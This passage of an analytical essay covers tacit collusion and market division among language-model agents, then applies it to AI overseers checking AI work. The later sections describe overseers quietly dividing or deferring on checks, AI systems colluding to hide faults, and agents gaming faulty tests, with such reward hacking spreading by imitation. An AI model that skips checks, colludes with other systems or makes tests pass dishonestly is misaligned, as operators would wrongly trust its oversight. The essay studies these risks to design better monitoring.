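| Both firms make equal, limited amounts | 30 | 30 | 50% | 0 | 70 | 1,500 |

(Units are for each product.)

In a typical run, the price was about 6 per unit below the Nash benchmark, and the firms' profits were slightly below it. The collusion index is −0.88 for prices and −0.02 for profits. The quantities are approximate, but even if the other firm had made none of the product, the price would have been 60, still below the Nash price.

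Lin and colleagues calculated the benchmarks with each firm limited to 100 units. This limit does not change the benchmarks, because a firm makes only 73 units at the Nash benchmark and 60 under full division.

The other firm also had little reason to sell more. With 80 units of a product already on sale, its best choice was to make 10 units and earn 50. It made 5 and earned 37.50, only 12.50 less. Under full division it would give up 200, so it would need a reason, such as fear of retaliation. Staying out of a market is a sign of collusion only if entering would be clearly profitable.

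The lower-cost firm made the larger mistake. It could have earned about 250 more per round by cutting its output from 80 units to 57.5. Lin and colleagues found that the agents rarely explored alternatives once they had settled, so poor search explains the typical run better than restraint does.

Such a split could still become harmful later. Once a rival has almost left, a firm can find that it earns more by producing less, and in one run a firm cut its output to roughly the monopoly level. The price of that product then rises towards 70, and the rival starts to forgo significant profit by staying out. An observer who tracked only market shares would hardly notice the change.

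### When cost savings outweigh the harm

In the opening example, full division costs buyers more than the sellers gain. It saves 267 per product in production costs, but it also reduces sales by 13.3 units per product, and buyers value those units at 356 more than the cheaper firm would spend to make them.

This result depends on the costs. If the higher cost were above about 53.6 instead of 50, full division would increase the combined gains of buyers and sellers, but buyers would still pay more. A competition authority that puts buyers first would then object to the division, while one that counts everyone's gains equally would not.

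### Adding a written rule and a system of fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) repeated the two-firm market with newer models and tested two ways of preventing division. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each of the six pairs had 15 runs in each of three conditions, or 90 runs per condition.

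In the baseline condition, the agents maximised profit. In the second, their instructions included a notice that prohibited coordinating quantities, specialising in some products while leaving others to competitors, and limiting output to raise prices. The notice said that regulators might monitor the agents but mentioned no specific penalty.

The third condition added an enforcement system outside the agents:

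1. A program checks the quantities for warning signs, including high concentration, high specialisation and firms that change output together. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
2. If it finds enough evidence, a second program moves the firm one step along a public scale from good standing to a warning, a fine and finally suspension.
3. Before the next round, both agents receive a notice with each firm's status and advice on how to recover.

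Fines start at 35 percent of the round's profit and rise to 75 and then 100 percent, with a minimum of 200. A firm can regain good standing after several rounds without violations. A suspended firm produces nothing for a set period, such as five rounds.

Even the lowest fine makes division unprofitable if the system applies it often enough. Full division pays a firm 356 more per round than competition, while a 35 percent fine on its profit of 1,800 costs it 630. A firm that cares only about money should therefore stop dividing if it expects a fine in more than about 56 percent of rounds.

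Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion). The average tier was 3.10 in the baseline, 3.02 with the written rule and 1.82 with enforcement. The share of runs in tier 4 was 50, 44 and 6 percent, respectively. The written rule made no reliable difference, but enforcement reduced market division for every pair.

| Pair | Baseline | Written rule | Enforcement |
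|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Pairs of different agents divided the products about as much as pairs of identical agents. Because there were always two firms, this is fairly direct evidence about the effect of similarity, separate from the number of firms. Two agents may not need to think alike to specialise when each can tell from its costs what to make.

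The enforcement system acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. Its effect therefore came from frequent, moderate penalties rather than from the threat of rarely used ones.

### What the tiers leave out

The tiers measure specialisation and concentration, not prices. A run falls in tier 4 if a firm devotes more than 84 percent of its output to one product, so the typical outcome in Lin and colleagues' experiment would count as severe collusion even though its price was below the Nash price. If both firms made 30 units of each product, the price would be at the joint-monopoly level, but the run would be in tier 0.

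Profits give a rough check on how collusive the baseline runs were. The two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds, because one of the published notices comes from round 25. Over 25 rounds, the firms would have earned 72,222 under competition (the Nash benchmark), so they earned at most 11 percent more than that. With full division, they would have earned 25 percent more. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or longer, the firms earned less than they would have under competition.

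Enforcement also used nearly the same measures as the grading, and its notices told firms to diversify across products. The lower tiers are therefore evidence that agents respond to penalties and clear advice, but not that buyers paid less. A firm could satisfy most of the checks by making more of the product that costs it more to make and less of the other. If both firms simply made equal amounts, the system would probably catch them, because it also checks for quantities that stay close together.

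Such a system could do harm, because it would fine two firms that specialised and sold cheaply, pushing production towards the firm with the higher cost. Adding price to the warning signs would reduce this problem, but the regulator would then need a good estimate of the competitive price.

### Why a written rule failed here and worked in a pricing study

It is surprising that the written rule failed, because an instruction not to collude pushed prices almost down to cost in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, since both experiments used GPT-5-mini. In the product experiment, that model specialised more with the written rule than without it.

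The two studies may differ partly because of what they measured. An agent that tries not to restrict output will produce more, probably of the product it can make cheaply. That lowers the price but also pushes the rival out, so the agent obeys one part of the rule while breaking another. The firms' average profit was 4 percent lower with the written rule, which fits this explanation, but the drop could be due to chance.

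The rule was also hard to follow. It prohibited specialising but required each agent to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit. With these costs, even a fully competitive firm specialises somewhat, and the rule did not specify how much was too much. A pricing agent can obey a ban on collusion simply by charging less, but an agent in the product market would have to make more of a product that costs it 50 a unit, which may earn it very little if the rival is already selling a lot.

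Written warnings don't always work for prices either. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three interventions on pairs of agents running DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the Nash benchmark. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that benchmark, so changing incentives worked better than a warning, as it did in the product market. Adding a random entrant lowered prices the most, but it also made the market less predictable, so the drop may not be due to the number of sellers alone.

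### Competitive and neutral wording

The main instruction can also affect how quickly agents specialise. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) compared two sets of instructions over ten rounds in a market with two products and two agents running Google's Gemini. One told each agent to outperform its named competitor, use aggressive tactics and capture market share. The other told it to maximise profit through efficient decisions and to balance supply and demand.

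Each firm dominated a different product after two rounds with the neutral wording, but the firms needed five rounds to reach partial specialisation with the competitive wording. Jain and Kiran suggest that talk of efficiency makes dividing the market look like the obvious solution, while aggressive language makes each firm less sure what the other will do.

A simpler explanation is that the competitive wording changed the agents' goal as well as their tone. An agent whose goal is to beat its rival and gain market share has a reason to stay in both products even if leaving one would raise its profit. The result may therefore be due more to incentives than to language. A better test would keep the same goal and change only the tone, or add the aggressive words without mentioning market share.

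Jain and Kiran report no repeated runs, so the difference between two rounds and five could also be chance. They do not report prices either. A perfect split after two rounds leaves little time for either firm to learn that the other would retaliate, so it is more likely that each agent immediately picked the product that looked best for it.

### When crowding is enough

Learners can also spread out because they earn less in crowded activities. Suppose eight learners choose among four activities, each worth 100 in total, and everyone in an activity shares its value equally. If five choose the first activity and one chooses each of the others, a learner in the first earns 20. It could earn 50 by moving, so some will move until there are two in each activity. Moving would then cut a learner's earnings from 50 to 33, so everyone stays. The learners need no patience, make no threats, and don't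 give up profitable opportunities to one another.

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) studied this kind of competition among eight simple learning programs. The programs made predictions under changing conditions, such as clear, rainy and stormy weather. In each round, every program chose one of five prediction methods, and only the program with the best result learned from its success. A program that happened to win in rainy weather therefore became better at making predictions in that weather and was more likely to win in it again.

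Li measured specialisation on a scale where 0 means a program's record was spread evenly over all conditions and 1 means it was concentrated in one. With competition alone, the average was 0.33, compared with 0.13 when the programs chose methods at random. It reached 0.75 when Li gave programs a bonus for succeeding in their main condition, so strong specialisation depended mostly on the bonus.

The index describes each program separately, so a high score does not prove that the programs specialised in different conditions from one another. Li also always used eight programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger groups specialise more. It does show that a group as large as eight can produce a pattern resembling market division even when no program is avoiding competition.

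Language-model agents don't always spread out across the available options, even when they would benefit. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of agents chose between two resources, A and B. Agents running Anthropic's Haiku chose A in every decision across 48 runs. In one test, agents running another model, Sol, also all chose A until each received a private random number. Agents whose number was at least 0.7 then chose B in 44 of 66 decisions, while the others never chose B.

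Copies of one model can crowd into the same place because they reason identically from identical information. In Lin and colleagues' market, the two copies had different costs, which gave them different reasons for their choices. Without such a difference, adding more copies could increase crowding instead of dividing the market more neatly.

### Only two agents so far

All the experiments found so far on tacit product division by language-model agents use two agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that studies of this kind are often limited to two-agent markets. So there is no direct evidence of how a third or fourth agent would affect division.

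The closest experiments with larger groups measure output rather than the division of products. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms chose quantities in three runs of 300 rounds. The four largest, which together held 95 percent of the market, produced less than at the Nash benchmark. The smallest took advantage of the higher price by producing more. Five agents can therefore limit output without talking, but these firms did not divide products.

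Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied simulated vending-machine businesses, typically four at one location. The agents could email each other, and one agent proposed a common price of $2.50 for standard items. The study examined the content of 2,583 emails but not which agents sold which products. Any division they agreed by email would also be explicit rather than tacit.

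### An experiment that would measure the number effect

The simplest way to extend Lin and colleagues' market would be to have as many products as firms, with each firm making one product more cheaply than the others can. But if the two costs stayed at 40 and 50, adding firms would also weaken the incentive to divide the market. The Friedman index would fall from 1.78 with two firms to 1.11 with five.

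Raising the higher cost slightly as firms are added solves this problem. With the costs in the table, the Friedman index stays at 1.78 and the discount factor needed for division stays at 0.36. Full division always gives a price of 70 and a profit of 1,800.

| Firms and products | Higher unit cost | Nash price | Cheapest firm's share at Nash | Nash profit | One-time gain from entering every other product |
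|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 64% | 1,444 | 200 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 53% | 1,204 | 335 |
| 4 | 53.4 | 60.1 | 50% | 1,068 | 412 |
| 5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 50% | 1,000 | 450 |

The limit of 100 units per firm would have to be removed. A firm that broke a four-way division would want to make about 110 units, so the limit would reduce its incentive to break the division.

Adding products also gives each agent more to read and more decisions to make. To separate this from the effect of more rivals, the experiment should include two-firm markets with four products, where each firm has lower costs for two of them. All agents should run the same model at first, and the researchers could then repeat the test at each group size with agents running different models. Every agent should know how many rivals it has, unlike those in Lin and colleagues' first version.

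A second set of markets should give every firm the same cost for every product. The firms would then have to guess which of them takes which product, and a split would save nothing in production costs. As the earlier worked example showed, adding firms hardly changes the incentives in such a market. But Lin and colleagues' pairs rarely specialised when their costs were equal. If pairs don't divide the products, larger groups can't do so less often, and the experiment would miss any tendency for larger groups to divide products less.

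A third set could add a firm without adding a product. That is closer to running one more agent, and theory suggests it should make division much harder.

Researchers should count a run as collusive division only if one firm makes nearly all the sales of each product and prices are also clearly above the Nash price for that number of firms. They should then make one firm sell in another's market for a round and see whether the others retaliate. If they do and the division returns, the agents are probably enforcing it, but if nobody reacts, the agents are more likely dividing the market out of habit. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) similarly argues for testing punishment directly, because an enforced cartel needs a different remedy from high prices that result from agents misreading their market.

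Researchers would need more than ten runs per group size. If half the pairs colluded and only a quarter of the larger groups did, they would need about 58 runs of each size for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

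## What this implies when a few AI agents check AI work

A company that uses AI agents to write software can have other agents check it. If several agents check the same work, they might come to leave parts of it to one another, as firms do when they divide markets. No experiment so far has put checking agents in this position, so applying the market findings to them is mostly inference.

### Overseers in place of firms

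The analogy pairs the two settings like this:

| In a market | In oversight |
|---|---|
| Firm | Overseer |
| Product or territory | Area of work, such as one part of a program |
| Output | Thorough checking |
| Entering a rival's market | Checking an area that another overseer has covered, or challenging its verdict |
| Open competition | Every overseer checks everything |
| Buyers | The people who rely on the checks |

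Overseers could divide the work by each skipping areas that another has covered, or by all looking at everything but never challenging one another's verdicts. The second would be harder to notice, because the logs would show that every overseer had opened every file. Either way, people would believe that several overseers had checked each area when only one had.

An operator can also save money by deliberately splitting the work among overseers. This does no hidden harm, because the operator knows that each area gets only one check. The problem arises when the operator has asked every overseer to check everything and they divide the work among themselves anyway.

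The analogy with firms is weakest on prices. When a firm restricts output, the price rises and its rivals earn more, but when an overseer checks less, the other overseers gain only if the operator's reward scheme causes them to.

### When checking less would pay

Suppose two overseers have two areas to check, with 100 faults in each. An overseer finds 80 percent of the faults in any area it checks, and the two miss faults independently. The operator awards one point for each fault found, and the overseers split the point if both find the same fault. Checking an area takes effort worth 30 points.

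When both agents check an area, each can expect to find 16 faults that the other misses and 64 that the other also finds. They split the points for the shared faults, so each can expect 48 points before subtracting effort.

| What the overseers do | Overseer 1's points | Overseer 2's points | Faults missed in area 1 | Faults missed in area 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both check both areas | 36 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
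| Each checks only its own area | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Overseer 2 goes back to checking both | 18 | 68 | 4 | 20 |

Overseer 2 has the same incentive to break the division as the seller that went back to selling its rival's product. The Friedman index is 0.78, so the division is stable when the discount factor is at least 0.56.

Whether splitting the work is collusion depends on how many points an overseer loses by checking an area. If the loss were less than 16 points, the overseers would earn more by both checking everything. If it were more than 48, neither would want to check a second area, so they would split the work without needing restraint or threats.

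Adding a third overseer without a third area breaks the division. The third overseer would earn nothing by staying out, but 6 points even if all three checked everything, so the other two could not deter it from entering. If a third area is added too, division becomes easier to sustain. The discount factor it needs falls to 0.47, because three overseers checking everything would each get a smaller share of each point. In this example, adding an overseer protects against division only if no new area is added with it.

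### Whether real overseers meet the conditions

The market findings apply to overseers only if overseers have something to gain from checking less. The language-model sellers had instructions to maximise profit, while most overseers only have instructions to find problems. Lee and colleagues argue that a reviewer agent in a software team has a role but no objective of its own, because it exists only to serve the team's goal. If so, the reviewer has no reason to check less in return for another overseer doing the same.

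An operator could accidentally give overseers a reason to leave one another's verdicts alone by scoring them on how often they agree, or by lowering an overseer's score when another overturns its verdict. A tight limit on computing time would also discourage checking, as in the example. Training on such scores might create habits that persist after the scoring stops, although this is speculation.

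They also need repeated contact. The same overseers may check thousands of pieces of work together, but a language model can use earlier cases only if the operator gives it a record or lets it keep notes. An operator can therefore erase the overseers' shared history by clearing the record, which is much easier than replacing a competitor in a market. But a fresh copy of the same model is likely to behave as the old one did, so clearing the record does not remove habits the overseers share.

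Overseers can tacitly divide the work only if each can see what the others do. They often can, because agents that work together commonly share files, comments and verdicts. The operator can change this by collecting verdicts separately and keeping them hidden until all are in.

Finally, an overseer needs a way to retaliate. It could respond to a challenge by checking the challenger's area more harshly, but this would deter only an overseer that minded having its verdicts overturned, not one that simply wants to find faults.

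Overseers that share records will often meet the conditions on contact and visibility, but the other two conditions depend on incentives that many overseers probably lack. Deliberate tacit division therefore seems unlikely among overseers with plain instructions, and more likely where the operator scores them against one another. The number of overseers should matter less when they have plain instructions, because experiments with people suggest that at least part of the effect of group size comes from incentives.

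### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

Economists have mostly studied a different kind of collusion in oversight, between a supervisor and the person they supervise. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives the example of an engineer who samples a worker's pieces, counts the faulty ones and reports to the employer. The employer sees only that the pieces have arrived.

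If the employer can observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, a fixed wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because lying earns nothing. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, they both do better by underreporting the faults and sharing the gain, which in this simple case makes the engineer useless to the employer.

The reward doesn't have to be money. Tirole cites research on French workplaces where foremen covered for their workers and had less trouble in the workshop as a result. Such favours depend on trust, so a long relationship makes them easier to sustain. It also helps that the worker knows what the supervisor saw and can tell whether the supervisor kept quiet, while the employer usually can't.

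Organisations can respond by rotating supervisors or hiring outsiders for short periods. Tirole points out that an anonymous referee for a journal deals with an author only once. Organisations can also use fixed rules that leave a supervisor little discretion, as the system of fines in the two-product market did.

An AI worker could do favours for an AI overseer, though it could not easily bribe one. It might present its work in a way that makes approval quick, or review the overseer's work leniently when their roles are reversed. Whether AI agents would trade such favours without being instructed to is an open question.

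Collusion can also stop a supervisor from looking. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish a supervisor who misreports what it found from one who accepts a payment to stop monitoring. The second resembles an AI overseer that stops checking an area. They find that an employer can ignore this second kind of collusion when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. AI checking is often cheap, which is one reason to worry more about what overseers report than about whether they look.

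### Setting two supervisors against each other

Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, show that a second supervisor can deter bribery if the two have reason to expose each other. Suppose an agent gains 100 if its supervisors hide the truth, so it will pay at most 100 in bribes, or 50 to each of two supervisors. The employer pays 60, more than the 50 bribe, to a supervisor who exposes a lying colleague, and fines the liar 60.

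If the other supervisor lies, telling the truth earns 60, while lying earns 50. If the other tells the truth, lying earns a bribe of 50 but brings a penalty of 60, a net loss of 10. Each supervisor therefore does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does.

Kofman and Lawarree note that collusion becomes more likely if this game repeats. If both supervisors lie, each earns 50 per period, while one that exposes the other earns 60 once and nothing afterwards. By the stability condition, they can keep lying at any discount factor above 10/60, or 0.17. Even a reward of 100 for exposing the other, the most the employer can afford, raises the threshold only to 0.50.

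The same calculation suggests why more supervisors would help. Three supervisors sharing the bribes would get 33 each, and four would get 25 each. With a reward of 100 for exposing the others, the thresholds are 0.67 and 0.75. These match the thresholds for sellers of identical products, and for a similar reason. Each added supervisor reduces the others' shares of the bribes but not the reward one supervisor can get for exposing the rest.

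This works only if a single honest supervisor can prove that the others lied, and if the supervisors want the reward. As noted earlier, AI overseers may not have anything to gain.

Paying for two full checks every time may cost too much, so Kofman and Lawarree also consider sending the second supervisor only some of the time. With realistic rewards and penalties, this fails if the employer always or never tells supervisors whether they are first or second. It works if the employer sometimes tells the second supervisor that it is second, without letting the agent know. A supervisor who knows it is second knows that the first has taken a bribe. It can collect a guaranteed reward by exposing the first, so it would demand a bribe larger than the agent can afford.

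The advice could backfire with AI overseers. An overseer that isn't motivated by rewards might approve the work partly because it was told that another overseer had.

An operator can also add a more trustworthy check. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. It may be best to use the external auditors at random. People could similarly recheck a random sample of the work that AI overseers approve. Kofman and Lawarree also found that harsher penalties make collusion more expensive to prevent, because a manager who faces a larger punishment is willing to pay a larger bribe.

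### Whether many different systems could unite

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extended the argument about numbers to AI systems far more capable than people. He argued that operators can readily avoid collusion among question-answering systems, even superintelligent ones, because many different systems are hard to unite. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he considers what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish system.

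This argument about numbers assumes that the systems decide separately. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of exposing a shared deception. If these chances are independent, two systems both stay silent 81 percent of the time, ten all stay silent 35 percent of the time, and twenty 12 percent. If the systems are copies that always make the same choice, they all stay silent 90 percent of the time, however many there are.

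Some critics object that copies of one system may have no reason to betray one another, and that very capable systems may find ways to cooperate that their designers did not anticipate. Even some people who find Drexler's argument convincing think it holds only with careful design and a large group of systems, and fails when just two systems face each other.

Another objection is that splitting AI into separate services doesn't remove the danger, because either the services lack what makes intelligence powerful or one of them has enough general intelligence to be dangerous by itself. Drexler replied that this confuses two of his proposals, since his argument about collusion doesn't assume any limit on intelligence. He holds that collusion is fragile under conditions that are natural to set up.

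The risk therefore depends mainly on how different the systems are, and buying them from different companies may not make them different enough. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion in Lee's markets, or specialisation in those of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Drexler's argument is stronger for systems that also have different information and different tasks.

It is also an argument about deliberate deception. Systems that fail to notice the same fault don't have to coordinate at all.

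### Three overseers that are no better than one

Suppose each overseer misses 20 percent of faults. If three overseers check everything and their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they divide the work, each fault gets one check and they miss 20 percent.

Now suppose the overseers do check everything, but half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot. All three miss the 10 percent of faults in that blind spot. Each independently misses one in nine of the remaining faults, so all three miss only another 0.1 percent or so of all faults. In total, about 10.1 percent of faults get past all three.

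| Overseers | Independent misses | Shared blind spot | Divided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

If overseers miss faults independently, each added overseer removes four-fifths of the faults that remain. If they share a blind spot, nearly all the benefit of adding overseers comes from the second one. If they have divided the work, adding more makes the checking faster but no more thorough.

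### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors in AI judges, language models that grade answers or choose between them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

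They also found that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. This bias appeared in all nine judges tested and remained after adjusting for accuracy. An overseer may therefore be lenient towards a worker that runs a similar model, even if the two are not colluding.

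Goel and colleagues measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, so free-form work could give different results. They also found that similarity and leniency are correlated, but did not show that similarity causes the leniency.

Later studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

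With a correlation of 0, k overseers are equivalent to k independent judges, and with a correlation of 1 they are equivalent to a single judge. The blind spot in the example above corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, which makes three overseers equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured several panels that chose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that checked e-commerce labels.

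| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, judge configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

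(Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.)

The three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors overlapped more than those of any other panel in the table. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated with each other as three models from Google were. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

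Adding weaker but different judges therefore brought more independent information. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models, because the weaker judges also cast wrong votes.

Kohli's panel did not clearly outperform its best judge. It scored 72.0 percent on one set of questions, compared with 71.8 percent for the best judge, and scored lower than the best judge on two other sets. The panel in *SynthAVE* did outperform every individual judge, so correlated panels can still be useful. An operator also may not know in advance which judge is best.

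These panels decided by majority, but an operator looking for faults might act on a single alarm. In that case, one overseer that detects a fault is enough, even if the others miss it. A weaker model from a different background could be more useful for raising alarms than for voting, although it might also raise more false ones.

### Telling division from a shared blind spot

A miss rate of 10 or 20 percent could have several causes, and the rate alone doesn't show which. To help separate them, the operator can reassign each area to an overseer that has not covered it, hide the earlier verdicts, and count the new faults found.

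Using the numbers from the example, the table shows what happens to 100 faults in one area when three overseers check it in turn.

| | If the overseers had divided the work | If they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first overseer | 80 | 80 |
| Added by the second | 16 | 8.9 |
| Added by the third | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Still missed | 0.8 | 10.1 |

A new overseer finds most of the faults the first one missed if the overseers had divided the areas among themselves, but fewer than half if they share a blind spot. In that case, a third overseer finds almost nothing.

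The operator needs to know how many faults there are, which is rarely possible with real work. One solution is to plant faults of known kinds in every area. If the overseers had divided the work, the faults they missed would depend on who had checked which area, whereas if they shared a blind spot, they would miss the same kinds of fault everywhere.

Hiding the earlier verdicts is essential because overseers that don't challenge one another's verdicts would find nothing new if they could see that another overseer had approved the work. The operator might then mistake their deference for a blind spot. Running the test with the earlier verdicts hidden and again with them visible would show how much of the problem comes from deference.

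The remedies differ as well. Reassigning overseers while keeping verdicts hidden can break up a division, but it can't help with faults that none of the overseers can see. Catching those faults requires a different kind of checker, such as a person or a model whose errors overlap less with theirs.

### Cheating that spreads by example

The most direct evidence about large groups of AI agents concerns cheating by workers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so a correct solution could not pass every test. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass anyway.

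Most experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Ninety-four percent of agents cheated after seeing in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, compared with 4 percent of agents whose record contained only honest work.

This was imitation rather than tacit collusion, because an agent gained nothing from a teammate's cheating and had no way to punish a teammate that stayed honest. Cheating depended on what the record showed. In one experiment, agents cheated 96 percent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, but 68 percent of the time if a line underneath showed that an audit had reversed the decision.

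Vaid offers two explanations that may both be right. An accepted cheat suggests that the system permits cheating, and it also shows other agents how to cheat. The second explanation would explain why rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected work did harm because other agents could still read it.

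Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

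A large group therefore did not prevent cheating, but size alone did not cause it either. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. Agents responded to the few colleagues whose work they could see, so the rest of the group made little difference.

A larger group could still be riskier because it is more likely to include an agent that cheats without being prompted by others. If each agent has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 4 percent in a group of four and 92 percent in a group of 256. One such agent can start the problem where agents imitate one another, whereas in a market one firm that stops cooperating can end the collusion.

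The spread also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. These agents wrote code rather than checking it, so we can only infer that overseers would copy a lenient colleague in the same way.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up, which partly supports Drexler's idea that one dissenter can undo a group. In teams with one cheater whose code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82 percent of agents still cheating after a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

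Switching to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. This fits Tirole's advice to keep relationships short, although here a new agent helps because it has not seen the bad example.

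An operator could distinguish imitation from tacit collusion among overseers by announcing that the current round is the last. Overseers that hold back for fear of retaliation should then start checking properly, while those that only copy one another should carry on as before.

### What extra overseers cost

Three overseers that each check everything cost about three times as much as one, and each finds fewer new faults than the one before. Out of 1,000 faults, the first finds 800. If the overseers miss faults independently, the second finds another 160, the third 32 and the fourth 6. If they share the blind spot, those additions fall to 89, 10 and 1.

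More overseers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5 percent of sound work and their errors are independent, three overseers together flag 14 percent of it and five flag 23 percent. Someone has to examine those cases and may start dismissing alarms if most turn out to be false.

Adding overseers can also make each one less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied security at nuclear sites, argued that extra guards can make a site less safe if they share a hidden weakness, if each relies on the others to stay alert, or if managers take greater risks because they feel protected.

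Unlike dividing the work, relying on others needs no restraint or retaliation. Each overseer puts in less effort when it expects someone else to catch what it misses, and a larger group gives it more reason to expect that. Even if their misses are independent, three overseers that each miss 60 percent of faults together miss 21.6 percent, slightly more than one careful overseer that misses 20 percent. Nobody has shown that AI overseers put in less effort for this reason, but an operator could test it by planting the same faults and telling some overseers that they are working alone and others that colleagues will also check.

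Sagan's point about managers also applies to operators that overestimate their overseers. Suppose an operator replaces one overseer with three, believes the three together miss 0.8 percent of faults, and lets its agents do three times as much work. If the overseers share the blind spot from the example, they actually miss 10.1 percent, and about 50 percent more faults would get through than before.
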